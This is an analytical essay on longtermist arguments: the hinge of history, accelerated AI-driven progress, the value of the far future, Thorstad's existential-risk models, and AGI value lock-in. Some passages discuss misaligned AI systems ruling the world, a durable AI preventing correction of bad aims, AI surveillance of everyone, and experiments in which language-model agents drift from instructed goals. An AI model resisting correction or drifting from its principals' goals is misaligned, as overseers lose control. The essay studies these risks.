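MacAskill's critics think his first argument fails because it treats centuries like lottery tickets, when later centuries depend on earlier ones. If people go extinct in one century, nobody can be influential in the next, and lock-in could leave later generations with little to decide. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, replied to the 2019 post that the starting probability should therefore fall over time.

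Ord uses a rule from the mathematician Laplace. If an event has not happened in n periods, and nobody has any idea how likely it is, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next period at 1 ÷ (n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a decisive event this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers to measure history in lives. He estimates that about a twentieth of all people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 1 in 20.

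| Assumption | Starting probability for this century |
|---|---|
| Every century is equally likely, over a trillion years with a 0.01% chance of lasting that long | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The same, but only the first tenth of that future counts | 1 in 100,000 |
| Every century is equally likely, over a million years | 1 in 10,000 |
| Laplace's rule, counting centuries | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Laplace's rule, counting lives | about 1 in 20 |

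MacAskill answered that Laplace's rule gives absurd results for similar claims. Under the rule, the first person would have to believe she had a 50% chance of being the strongest person who would ever live. The result also depends on whether one starts counting from the first humans, the first mammals or the industrial revolution. Ord replied that he would use the rule only where one event rules out later ones, as extinction does, so it wouldn't apply to the strength example. He added that MacAskill's method proves too much, because it implies that extinction or lock-in in the next century is almost impossible before anyone has looked at the dangers.

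Ord is right about dependence, but his figures estimate how likely a decisive event is, whereas MacAskill asks how much good a person can do about it. A decisive event that nobody could foresee would make a century pivotal without making anyone in it influential. The table also shows that no single starting probability should count for much, because reasonable assumptions lead to probabilities that differ by a factor of 50,000. The conclusion therefore has to depend mostly on evidence about AI.

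MacAskill agrees that earlier people can affect more of the future, but he thinks it makes little difference, because the first person has only twice as many lives ahead of her as the person in the middle. This comparison leaves out how later generations depend on earlier ones. The first generation could cancel every choice the last one will make, while the last can do nothing to the first. Still, earlier generations aren't always more powerful. MacAskill quotes C. S. Lewis, who imagined one dominant age, perhaps the hundredth century AD, that would resist its ancestors and control its descendants.

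In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) finds two further problems. First, MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity will survive and spread to the stars. Anyone certain of that would have no reason to fear extinction this century, which is the main worry of many people who call this century decisive. Second, if survival is uncertain, the probability has to be averaged over the possible futures instead of calculated by dividing 1 by the expected number of future people. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that 10,000 centuries remain. The expected number of centuries is about 9,000, so dividing gives odds of 1 in 9,000. The correct average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/10,000, or about 10%, because this century is bound to be the most influential one left if no others follow, though that kind of importance means fairly little unless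 people can reduce the risk.

Mogensen also criticizes MacAskill for leaving the boundary between spending and investing vague. Much of what past people did for the future worked by changing the knowledge, wealth and aims of later generations. MacAskill counts some of this as investment, so it doesn't add to past people's influence. His claim that influence has grown over time depends heavily on where the boundary lies.

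MacAskill moves closer to Karnofsky by conceding that rapid growth is the strongest argument that our time is unusually influential, because a fast-growing society is more likely to come across a critical technology. He says that someone who gives a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of very fast growth should give at least a 10% chance that it falls in the 10,000-year period we live in. If that 10% is spread evenly, each century gets only a 1 in 1,000 chance. Karnofsky therefore needs a reason to give this century more than an even share, and he points to AI.

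### A century of progress in ten years

By March 2025 MacAskill was himself arguing that such an acceleration could happen. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) claim that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Their argument starts from the growth of AI research effort, their term for the amount of human research work that all AI systems together could replace. On the trends they describe, better software lets the same number of chips run about 10 times as many equally capable systems each year, and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends make AI research effort grow 25-fold a year, compared with at most 4% for human research.

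The comparison matters only once AI systems can collectively do almost all the mental work of human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this parity and expect it within two decades. They then ask how much extra research would produce a hundred years of progress in ten. In their model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4, where S is research effort and A is the level of technology. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress because some duplicate one another's work, and each advance makes the next one harder to find. To make progress ten times as fast, effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, then grow by 40% a year to offset the increasing difficulty. By the end of the decade, effort must be 21.5 × 1.4^10, or roughly 600, times its original level.

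Even their conservative scenario far exceeds this. In it, training runs have stopped growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. In the model, that growth produces more than 300 years of progress.

Laboratories also need equipment, and some experiments take years however clever their designers are. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could choose better experiments, run simulations and advance quickly in fields such as mathematics. To allow for physical limits, they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten million. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade, or far more, is "more likely than not". That decade would start soon after parity, not in 2025.

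The result depends heavily on how quickly extra researchers stop being useful. In a footnote, they consider a model, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which each doubling of effort adds the same fixed amount to the growth rate. Ten million times the effort then raises technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. Growth reaches that rate only at the end of the decade, and if effort grows steadily, the decade contains about 70 years' worth of progress. This estimate leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which would lower it further. They accept that on these assumptions their case "no longer seems clear".

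AI researchers were divided on a similar question in a 2024 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents assessed the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was a 41–60% chance that this argument was broadly correct. Respondents also gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI, and an 80% chance within thirty.

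The evidence from 2026 is stronger for the growth of AI abilities than for AI's effect on the economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse had cited measurements by the research group METR, in which the length of machine-learning tasks that AI systems could generally complete doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time for its software tasks since 2024 at 89 days, though METR has since said that its tests become unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. World output was still growing by a few per cent a year. This doesn't refute a forecast about the decade after parity, because parity has not yet arrived. But the forecast depends on abundant AI research leading to much faster progress across the whole economy, which nobody has observed.

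MacAskill's views have changed a lot since his work on the hinge of history, in which he noted signs that growth in the richest countries was slowing and thought that humanity might remain mostly on Earth for thousands of years. He and Moorhouse now say that a century of progress in a decade is likely if companies keep scaling AI without an agreement to slow down. They don't claim that ours is the most influential century ever, and their growth model wouldn't show that it is, because a century of inventions in ten years could still leave later people free to change almost everything.

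His practical advice has changed more clearly. He once stressed the case for leaving resources to later people who would know more. He and Moorhouse now argue that some hard-to-reverse decisions will arrive before superintelligent advisers can help, and that some opportunities to prepare will close early. They give the example of agreements to share power, which may be possible only while nobody knows who will end up holding it. A fund that pays out in 200 years would be too late to help secure such an agreement.

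## Nick Bostrom's 2003 estimate of the value of the far future

If some period does decide how the far future goes, that period's importance depends on what the future could contain. In the best-known estimate, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, estimated how many lives nearby galaxies could support. He concluded that ensuring humanity's survival matters far more than reaching those galaxies quickly. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has since argued that such calculations greatly overstate the value of preventing extinction, especially for people who think extinction is likely.

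### Lives lost per second

Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has ten trillion (10^13) stars. He uses an unpublished manuscript's estimate that a civilisation able to build machines atom by atom could surround a star with computers performing 10^42 operations a second. He assumes that a human brain performs at most about 10^17, so each star could run 10^25 simulated minds and the whole supercluster could run 10^38. If each mind lives for a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so each second of delay means about 3 × 10^28 fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

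He then repeats the calculation for biological people only. If an average star could support ten billion of them, the supercluster could hold 10^23. Each second of delay would then mean more than 10^13 fewer lives, over a thousand times the world's present population.

Bostrom writes that the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge. That is reasonable for the estimates of stars and computing power, because an error by a factor of a million would still leave 10^32 digital lives per century. But biological people make up only one part in 10^15 of the larger estimate, so almost the entire total depends on digital minds having experiences that matter morally.

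Being unsure whether digital minds count lowers the estimate much less than being certain they don't. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that they count, the expected number of digital lives that matter is still 10^32 per century, a billion times the biological figure. Digital lives make up most of the expected total unless that chance is below 1 in 10^15, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify so small a probability. Bostrom assumes that a computer simulating a brain and its surroundings in enough detail would produce experiences like ours, but he doesn't argue for this in the paper, and Rees has come to doubt it.

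The estimate also assumes that the lives would be worth living. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, because most people think that present lives are worthwhile and a civilisation able to settle the stars could probably provide at least tolerable conditions. But such a civilisation might not choose to provide them. If it ran 10^38 miserable minds, the same calculation would give the size of the harm.

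### Why safety comes before speed

By Bostrom's estimate, settling the supercluster one second sooner would add 10^29 lives, more than any charity could save. He nevertheless rejects the conclusion that people should hurry, because galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could change the date of settlement by only years or decades.

If the settled future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, a year's delay loses a billionth of the total value. One percentage point of existential risk reduces the expected value by a hundredth, as much as ten million years of delay. The comparison is the same whether the stars support 10^38 digital minds or 10^23 biological people, because the number of lives per year cancels out.

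A ten-year delay would be worth accepting if it reduced existential risk by more than one part in 100 million. Bostrom therefore tells utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". The result depends on how long the future lasts. If it lasted only 10,000 years, reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of only a century.

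The calculation also leaves out the danger of waiting. Suppose wars and pandemics have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and some new technology would end that danger. Delaying the technology by ten years would then add about one percentage point of risk. If that technology were AI, a ten-year pause in its development would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than a point to be worthwhile. Safety would still take priority over speed, but developing a technology faster would sometimes reduce the overall risk of extinction.

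Bostrom's title phrase, "astronomical waste", refers to the loss from expanding into space late. Many later writers use it differently, and a forum encyclopedia entry, also called *Astronomical waste*, notes that they typically mean the loss from never expanding at all.

Bostrom's conclusion doesn't require strict utilitarianism. He thinks it also holds for people who value friendship or creativity, provided that a significant part of what they value adds up across people and isn't discounted too heavily over time. Adopting a person-affecting view changes the conclusion more. On that view, extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, a terrible loss but comparable to those from poverty and disease. If some of those people had even a 1% chance of living long enough to enjoy a settled galaxy, they would gain from faster technology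 as well as from safety. Bostrom returned to the trade-off between speed and safety in a 2026 paper in which he counts only people alive now.

### Thorstad's model with constant risk

Many people who want to prevent extinction also think it is quite likely. Ord, for example, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad (2023) argues that believing the risk is high undermines the case for prioritising its prevention. He accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully and that people should maximise expected value, so he objects only to the model of the future.

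He begins with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each century carries the same probability of extinction, r. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − r)^2, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + ... = v(1 − r) ÷ r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

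Now suppose that somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for the later ones, which add up to v ÷ r. The gain is therefore

f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v.

Removing all of this century's risk produces an expected gain of one century, whatever the size of the risk. If the risk is 20% per century, removing it for this century adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries. If it is 1%, removing it adds one percentage point to the chance of a future worth a hundred centuries.

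Thorstad's model is even less favourable to pessimists if people can reduce the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. A one-point reduction is worth 0.01 × v ÷ r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century, so it is worth less when the risk is higher. At a risk of 20%, it is worth five years. Bostrom's figure was ten million years, two million times as much, because he assumes that a civilisation that avoids catastrophe lasts a billion years, while in Thorstad's model it soon faces the next catastrophe.

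Even a permanent reduction in risk may be worth surprisingly little. Thorstad shows that if r is the starting risk per century and v is the value of a century, cutting the risk by a fraction f in every century is worth f ÷ (1 − f) × v ÷ r. At a starting risk of 20%, a permanent cut of one-tenth is worth as much as five-ninths of a century, and a permanent cut of nine-tenths is worth as much as 45 centuries.

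### Growth in the value of a century

Thorstad doesn't think every century will be worth the same. If the value of a century grew in proportion to its number, so that the hundredth was worth a hundred times the first, removing this century's 20% risk would be worth five present centuries. If value grew with the square of the number, removing the risk would be worth 45. If it grew with the cube, as it might if settlers spread in all directions at a constant speed, the figure would be 605.

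These figures stay fairly small because a steady risk reduces the chance of survival faster than expansion increases the value of surviving. Settling the Virgo Supercluster would take tens of millions of years even near the speed of light. At a risk of 20% per century, the chance of surviving just ten million years is about 1 in 10^9,691, so the enormous number of lives possible after settlement adds very little to the estimates.

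But Bostrom's own figures suggest that value could grow much faster. The Sun alone could support 10^25 digital minds, about 10^15 times as many as ten billion people. Suppose people built the necessary computers this century, and each later century was worth 10^15 times the present one. If humanity survived this century, it would last four more on average at a 20% risk per century. Removing this century's risk would be worth 0.2 × 4 × 10^15, or 8 × 10^14 present centuries, even if the risk in later centuries never fell. A commenter on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* makes a related objection. He thinks the energy available from the Sun could make a future century worth over a billion times as much as this one.

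Thorstad answers that his results hold under several kinds of growth, and he invites the commenter to work out the alternative. In the paper, he also rejects endless exponential growth, for much the same reasons as Karnofsky. That objection is good, but a single jump in population doesn't require endless growth. His model therefore shows that high risk greatly weakens the case for preventing extinction unless the value of a century soon rises enormously. Whether that happens depends partly on whether anyone builds large numbers of digital minds whose lives matter morally.

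### Further corrections to the calculations

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023; published in *Ethics* in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*) criticises several other calculations. In one, from a 2013 article, Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth at a time for another billion years. That would mean 10^16 future lives, so Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation.

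Thorstad objects that this risk is cumulative, meaning it is the chance of a catastrophe at any point in a billion years. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving those ten million centuries, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%. A seemingly tiny reduction in cumulative risk would therefore require every later generation to keep its own risk extremely low.

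Bostrom could reply that later centuries may be safe anyway, so the disagreement is again about whether risk will fall. If humanity had a 10% chance of lasting the full billion years after surviving this century, reducing this century's risk by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point would be enough to save the 100 million lives.

Thorstad also thinks that calculations about one danger often ignore the others. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if the world spent $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1% of its existing level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. One of their three estimates was $18 to $50. Thorstad gets $35,000 to $100,000 by assuming that the total risk from all causes is 20% per century and that the spending helps only this century.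 He estimates that the best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100. The same correction applies to AI safety, because preventing an AI catastrophe is worth less if a pandemic or war is likely to cause extinction soon afterwards.

His third correction is that a planet may have far fewer people than it can support. Fertility has fallen below two children per woman in most rich countries, and demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking around the end of this century. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, compared with Bostrom's 10^16. But nobody can reliably predict birth rates for the next thousand years, and even a 1% chance of Bostrom's scenario would add 10^14 lives in expectation, thousands of times as many as Geruso and Spears project.

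Slower settlement of space also weakens the case for spending on preventing extinction. Christian Tarsney modelled a civilisation that spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, spending a million dollars on preventing extinction does more good than spending it on global health if the later risk of extinction is below about 0.0135% a year. Thorstad assumes instead that each colony grows for a thousand years before sending settlers to a star five light years away. The risk then has to be below 0.00145% a year, nearly ten times lower.

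None of this reduces Bostrom's total for digital minds by much, because they needn't have children or wait for planets to fill up. Thorstad himself writes that digital populations designed to value expansion might come much closer than humans to their maximum size. Anyone who counts such minds might therefore want to protect them "even at the expense of" future humans. He leaves readers to judge this implication, which some would take as a reason to accept the larger estimate and others as a reason to distrust calculations that lead to it.

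### The time of perils

People who believe that extinction is likely can still defend Bostrom's conclusion if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between discovering powerful technologies and learning to control them. Those that get through may be safe for a very long time.

Thorstad adds this possibility to his model. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. A civilisation that survives this century can then expect a future worth 1 ÷ 0.0001, or 10,000 centuries, counting this one. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by 20 percentage points, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 10,000, or 2,000 centuries.

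If the dangerous period lasts for N centuries and the later risk is s, the value of removing this century's risk is

v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s) ÷ s.

The first part is never worth more than one century. The second depends on reaching safety, which requires also surviving the other N − 1 dangerous centuries. The table gives the result when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

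| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 centuries | 16 | 9 | 4 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 160 | 83 | 28 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 820 | 269 | 30 | 1 |
| 0.0001% | 200,000 | 160,000 | 82,000 | 27,000 | 2,900 | 5 |

Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first person has good reason to spend a great deal on safety. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever she does on the first day, so she might do better to enjoy that day.

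For a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk to be worth a ten-million-year delay, as Bostrom claims, the later risk would have to be even lower, at about one in ten million per century. Thorstad agrees that preventing extinction could be astronomically valuable if a short dangerous period were followed by very low risk, but he doubts that there are good reasons to expect this.

### What could make the risk fall

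Pessimists usually blame new technology for the present danger. Thorstad points out that future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad says they offer few details. He considers greater international unity as an example. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to care about everyone instead of only its own citizens, it would count 20 times as many people. For China or India, which each have over 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Greater unity might lead governments to take extinction more seriously, but cutting the risk from 20% to 0.01% would be a 2,000-fold reduction.

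Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, while they have more to lose by dying. In his model, a society that allocates its resources well moves workers and research into safety fast enough to bring the risk towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists fear technology. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a device for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could push one towards it. And governments may underinvest in safety because each country would rather let others pay for it.

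Settling space might not help soon enough either. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only about 1 in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that an AI system that had taken over the Earth would leave a few colonists on Mars alone. The distances between stars could give better protection, but only after thousands of years of settlement.

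Carl Shulman is more optimistic. According to *Duration of the time of perils*, he thinks existential risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries, because cheap detectors and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases and local factories could rebuild industry after a war. Unlike Sagan, who hoped for wisdom, Shulman gives specific ways the risk could fall. But each deals with a known threat and gives little reason to expect protection from weapons that nobody has invented yet.

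Readers of Thorstad's forum post also disagree about how surprising a fall in risk would be. One argues that today's high risk is more surprising, since humanity couldn't have survived for so long at a risk of 20% per century, and that a return to low risk is no stranger than a permanent rise. Another replies that risk might fluctuate or keep rising with technology, and that the pessimist needs a very large fall after a short period of danger. Past survival shows that the earlier risk was low, but not what the risk will be after inventions that our ancestors never faced.

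### Whether AI could end the time of perils

In a footnote to *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad mentions the possibility that matters most here, Bostrom's suggestion that AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under one entity able to manage existential risks. He does not answer it, saying that doing so would involve too many questions about AI for one paper. His arguments against relying on wisdom, wealth or space settlement to end the period largely do not address this possibility.

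A forum reply to Thorstad, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, gives two reasons why AI could make the future safer. First, the risk from AI may come mostly from the transition to superintelligence. Humanity might survive that transition and never face the danger again, whereas nuclear war remains possible every year that countries have the weapons. Second, a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over all competitors might remove the other dangers.

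The first reason isn't enough on its own, and almost all the extra value comes from the second. Suppose AI accounts for half of a 20% risk this century, and the other half continues in every later century. Removing this century's risk would then be worth two centuries (0.2 ÷ 0.1). For it to be worth 2,000 centuries, the remaining 10% risk would also have to fall to 0.01%.

The forum reply gives a 5% or 10% chance that AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development will make humanity safe in the long run. At 5%, removing this century's risk is worth about 101 centuries (0.05 × 2,000 + 0.95 × 1), if safety means a 0.01% risk per century from next century on and the alternative is a constant 20%. A commenter asks why the chance shouldn't be 50%, or 0.5%, which would give 11 centuries. The author answers that the figure is just a subjective judgement.

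Uncertainty about the extinction risk also strengthens the optimists' case. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction. At that rate, humanity has less than 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate is at least ten times too high. Someone who found 0.1% and 0.01% equally plausible should give humanity about an 18% chance of lasting that long, nearly all of it from the lower rate. This is a serious weakness in any argument that relies on a single constant risk. Thorstad can still answer that a small chance of very low risk needs some support, since the whole result may depend on it.

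AI could also make the dangerous period more intense. If it produced a century of inventions in ten years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, people would have less time to prepare for each new weapon. The period might be much shorter, but that would help only if the number of dangerous inventions is limited or defences improve as fast as attacks.

A risk of 0.01% per century means surviving for a million years on average. A single AI system that held the risk that low would need to keep its purpose and its advantage over every rival for about as long. An equally durable system with bad aims could prevent anyone from ever correcting them.

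## Whether AI could fix values for millions of years

Today's choices would matter to machines a billion years from now only if some effect of those choices lasted that long. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed argument that this could happen. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The three argue that AGI would let people record almost any set of values, build an institution of AI systems to pursue them, and expect it to stay faithful to those values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

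Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by how predictable the future is. Before a lock-in, even a very well-informed observer would be unsure how some important feature of the far future will turn out. Afterwards, only a few outcomes are still likely. In *The Precipice*, Ord instead calls a feature locked in when it is almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues want their definition to include cases where change is possible but never happens, such as an AI government that could change its laws but never wants to.

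They argue that lock-in would be feasible but say little about whether it is likely. Their argument depends on three conditions. First, people must have built AGI that can do any task as well and as cheaply as a person. Second, they must have solved the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Third, the institution must have military and economic power that nobody can contest, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up.

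### Why past regimes and creeds changed

History gives little reason to expect such permanence. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. Finnveden and colleagues examine the causes of such changes and ask which an AI-run world government would still face.

A world government would have no foreign enemies, and its people would have no other countries to compare it with. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

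Caplan also thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, since each new leader could have different ideas. AI systems don't age, and a copy can replace one that breaks. But an analysis by researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. On that estimate, immortality alone would do little to preserve a regime.

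Rulers also depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or join a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that leaders with loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would need far fewer human supporters, and that permanent loyalty would be much easier to get from AI systems than from people.

New technology is harder to rule out as a source of change. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect this kind of change to stop once people have invented everything important. They think it implausible that any invention before then could let a weak faction overpower an institution that already dominates the world. That may be right, but it is a claim about inventions that don't exist yet.

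### Storing values without loss

Written texts preserve values imperfectly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they would think about a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing whole minds. These could be computer emulations of the founders' brains, or AI systems that had spent a long time asking the founders how to apply their principles to difficult cases. Later generations could start up a stored mind and ask for its judgement.

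Such a mind would be a very long string of bits, and computers can protect bits extremely well by keeping several copies of each. Suppose that each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping on a given day, and that the machine resets all copies to the majority value every night. With five copies, three must flip on the same day to cause an error. A mind of one petabyte, or 8 × 10^15 bits, would pick up about 29 errors in a billion years. With seven copies, the chance of even one error in that time would be about one in ten million. Engineers already use error-correcting codes that need less extra storage. Computers can protect their calculations similarly, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result.

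Protecting against larger accidents requires keeping copies in different places. If five data centres each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being out of action on any given day, and any that failed were back in service the next, the chance of all five failing on the same day within a billion years would be about 1 in 2,700.

These calculations assume that failures are independent. A world war could destroy all five data centres together, and an administrator with the right password could delete every copy. Finnveden and colleagues accept this and conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy the stored values, so the institution would still have to prevent both.

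### Keeping AI systems loyal

Error correction protects data from damage, but a program that is running correctly can still change its aims as it learns. An AI system that manages anything important has to learn new facts and adjust its habits. If its values are mixed up with its habits, as human values seem to be, experience might gradually change those values. Writers on AI call this value drift.

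The argument by Finnveden and colleagues first requires AI systems that start out with the right goals. They think people could probably achieve this with enough time, because lock-in needs only an easier version of alignment. Human-level systems would be enough. A dominant institution could ban rival systems, so its own could be slow and expensive. The founders might also accept a system that only roughly shared their values if the alternative was to trust many generations of humans. If nobody solves alignment in time, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to rule the world. They don't discuss whether those systems' values would be stable.

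To prevent later drift, the institution could often reset its AI systems to a state it had already tested. For an important decision, it could start up the original mind, which would have had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needed to know. It could start several copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them discuss the answer. Less experienced systems could supervise those that need long experience in a job, and could at least stop them from doing anything catastrophic. Many systems with slightly different backgrounds could also vote, which would cancel out random drift.

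Some new arguments might still change every copy's mind. A cautious institution could keep its systems away from such arguments, or even halt all philosophy. It could also halt technological progress, so that its founders' principles would never have to be applied to a situation the founders hadn't foreseen. This might work for millions of years, but a civilisation that stopped inventing too early could be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

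One objection to the whole argument is that everyone who thinks about ethics for long enough may reach similar conclusions. Two institutions with opposite founding values would then end up behaving alike, and it would hardly matter which one people built. Finnveden and colleagues concede that, if so, their claim would be false of any institution that kept doing philosophy. It would still apply to institutions that refused to do so. Convergence would therefore make open-minded founders less influential without reducing the danger from dogmatic ones.

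### How well current AI systems keep their goals

Experiments with language models test a small part of this proposal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models in charge of a simulated share portfolio. They told each model either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, then sent it news and emails that favoured the other goal. They scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), based on how much less the model invested in line with its instructions than it did without this pressure.

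All four models drifted from their goal. When the instructions only stated the profit goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the models to pursue that goal and ignore everything else reduced the drift significantly. The best system, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), about the length of a novel.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps. They then asked these models to continue from the record of an older model, GPT-4o-mini, that had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued the drift. In a harder version, where GPT-4o-mini had first spent 32 steps on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal within ten steps. Most of the others recognised that goal and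 bought the right shares, but failed to sell the old ones.

These results give some support to resets, since models that started with a clean record did well. They also identify a difficulty, because a freshly started system must learn what has happened before it can judge a situation, and it may get that information from systems that have already drifted.

The tests are far too short to show the reliability that lock-in would need. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. Menon and colleagues ran each model ten times for 30 steps, or 300 steps in total, so even a perfect result would be compatible with one failure in every hundred steps. An institution that made one important decision a day would make 365 million in a million years. The tests also measure whether a model follows written instructions,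 which may differ from how firmly it holds values that its makers trained into it.

There is better evidence on majority votes, and it is less encouraging. Votes remove errors only if the voters make different mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for *N* voters whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*. They are worth only

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. At a correlation of 0.3, eight voters are worth 2.6 votes, and a million voters are worth 3.3. The obvious remedy is to make the voters think differently, much as Finnveden and colleagues suggest with their different backgrounds. It did not work in the competition mathematics that the paper studied, where the voters received different problem-solving strategies.

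Using different models may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. When several models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. An institution staffed by copies of one well-tested design would be using accurate models from a single developer.

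Mistakes about law and mathematics differ from changes in values, and Finnveden and colleagues claim only that votes among copies remove random drift. But if an argument exploited a flaw in the original design, every copy would probably accept it, and a unanimous vote would look like proof that nothing had gone wrong.

### Disasters and rivals

An institution with loyal AI systems would still have to survive external disasters. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need. Finnveden and colleagues point out that machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared.

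People who opposed the institution might be more dangerous. In the extreme case, it could assign one AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour, according to Finnveden and colleagues. At that price, watching eight billion people for a year would have cost about $700 trillion, seven times the world's output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to 7% of today's output. They report that prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and at those rates a hundredfold drop would take about eight to 26 years. They doubt that this much surveillance would be needed, because the institution would mainly need to stop people building weapons of mass destruction or founding rival settlements in space.

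All this assumes that one institution is already dominant. If several powers were competing, a state that tried to prevent drift by halting philosophy, restricting its inventors and keeping its AI systems slow enough to check could lose to a less careful rival. Moravec's claim that the fastest expanders eventually dominate would then apply, and competition would gradually replace the founders' values with whatever values helped states to grow. Finnveden and colleagues reply that competition might matter less if AI systems with different aims were equally good at gathering resources. A system that aimed to build temples could delay the temples and expand as fast as any other. This reply holds only if such a system would wait, and would remain loyal while it did.

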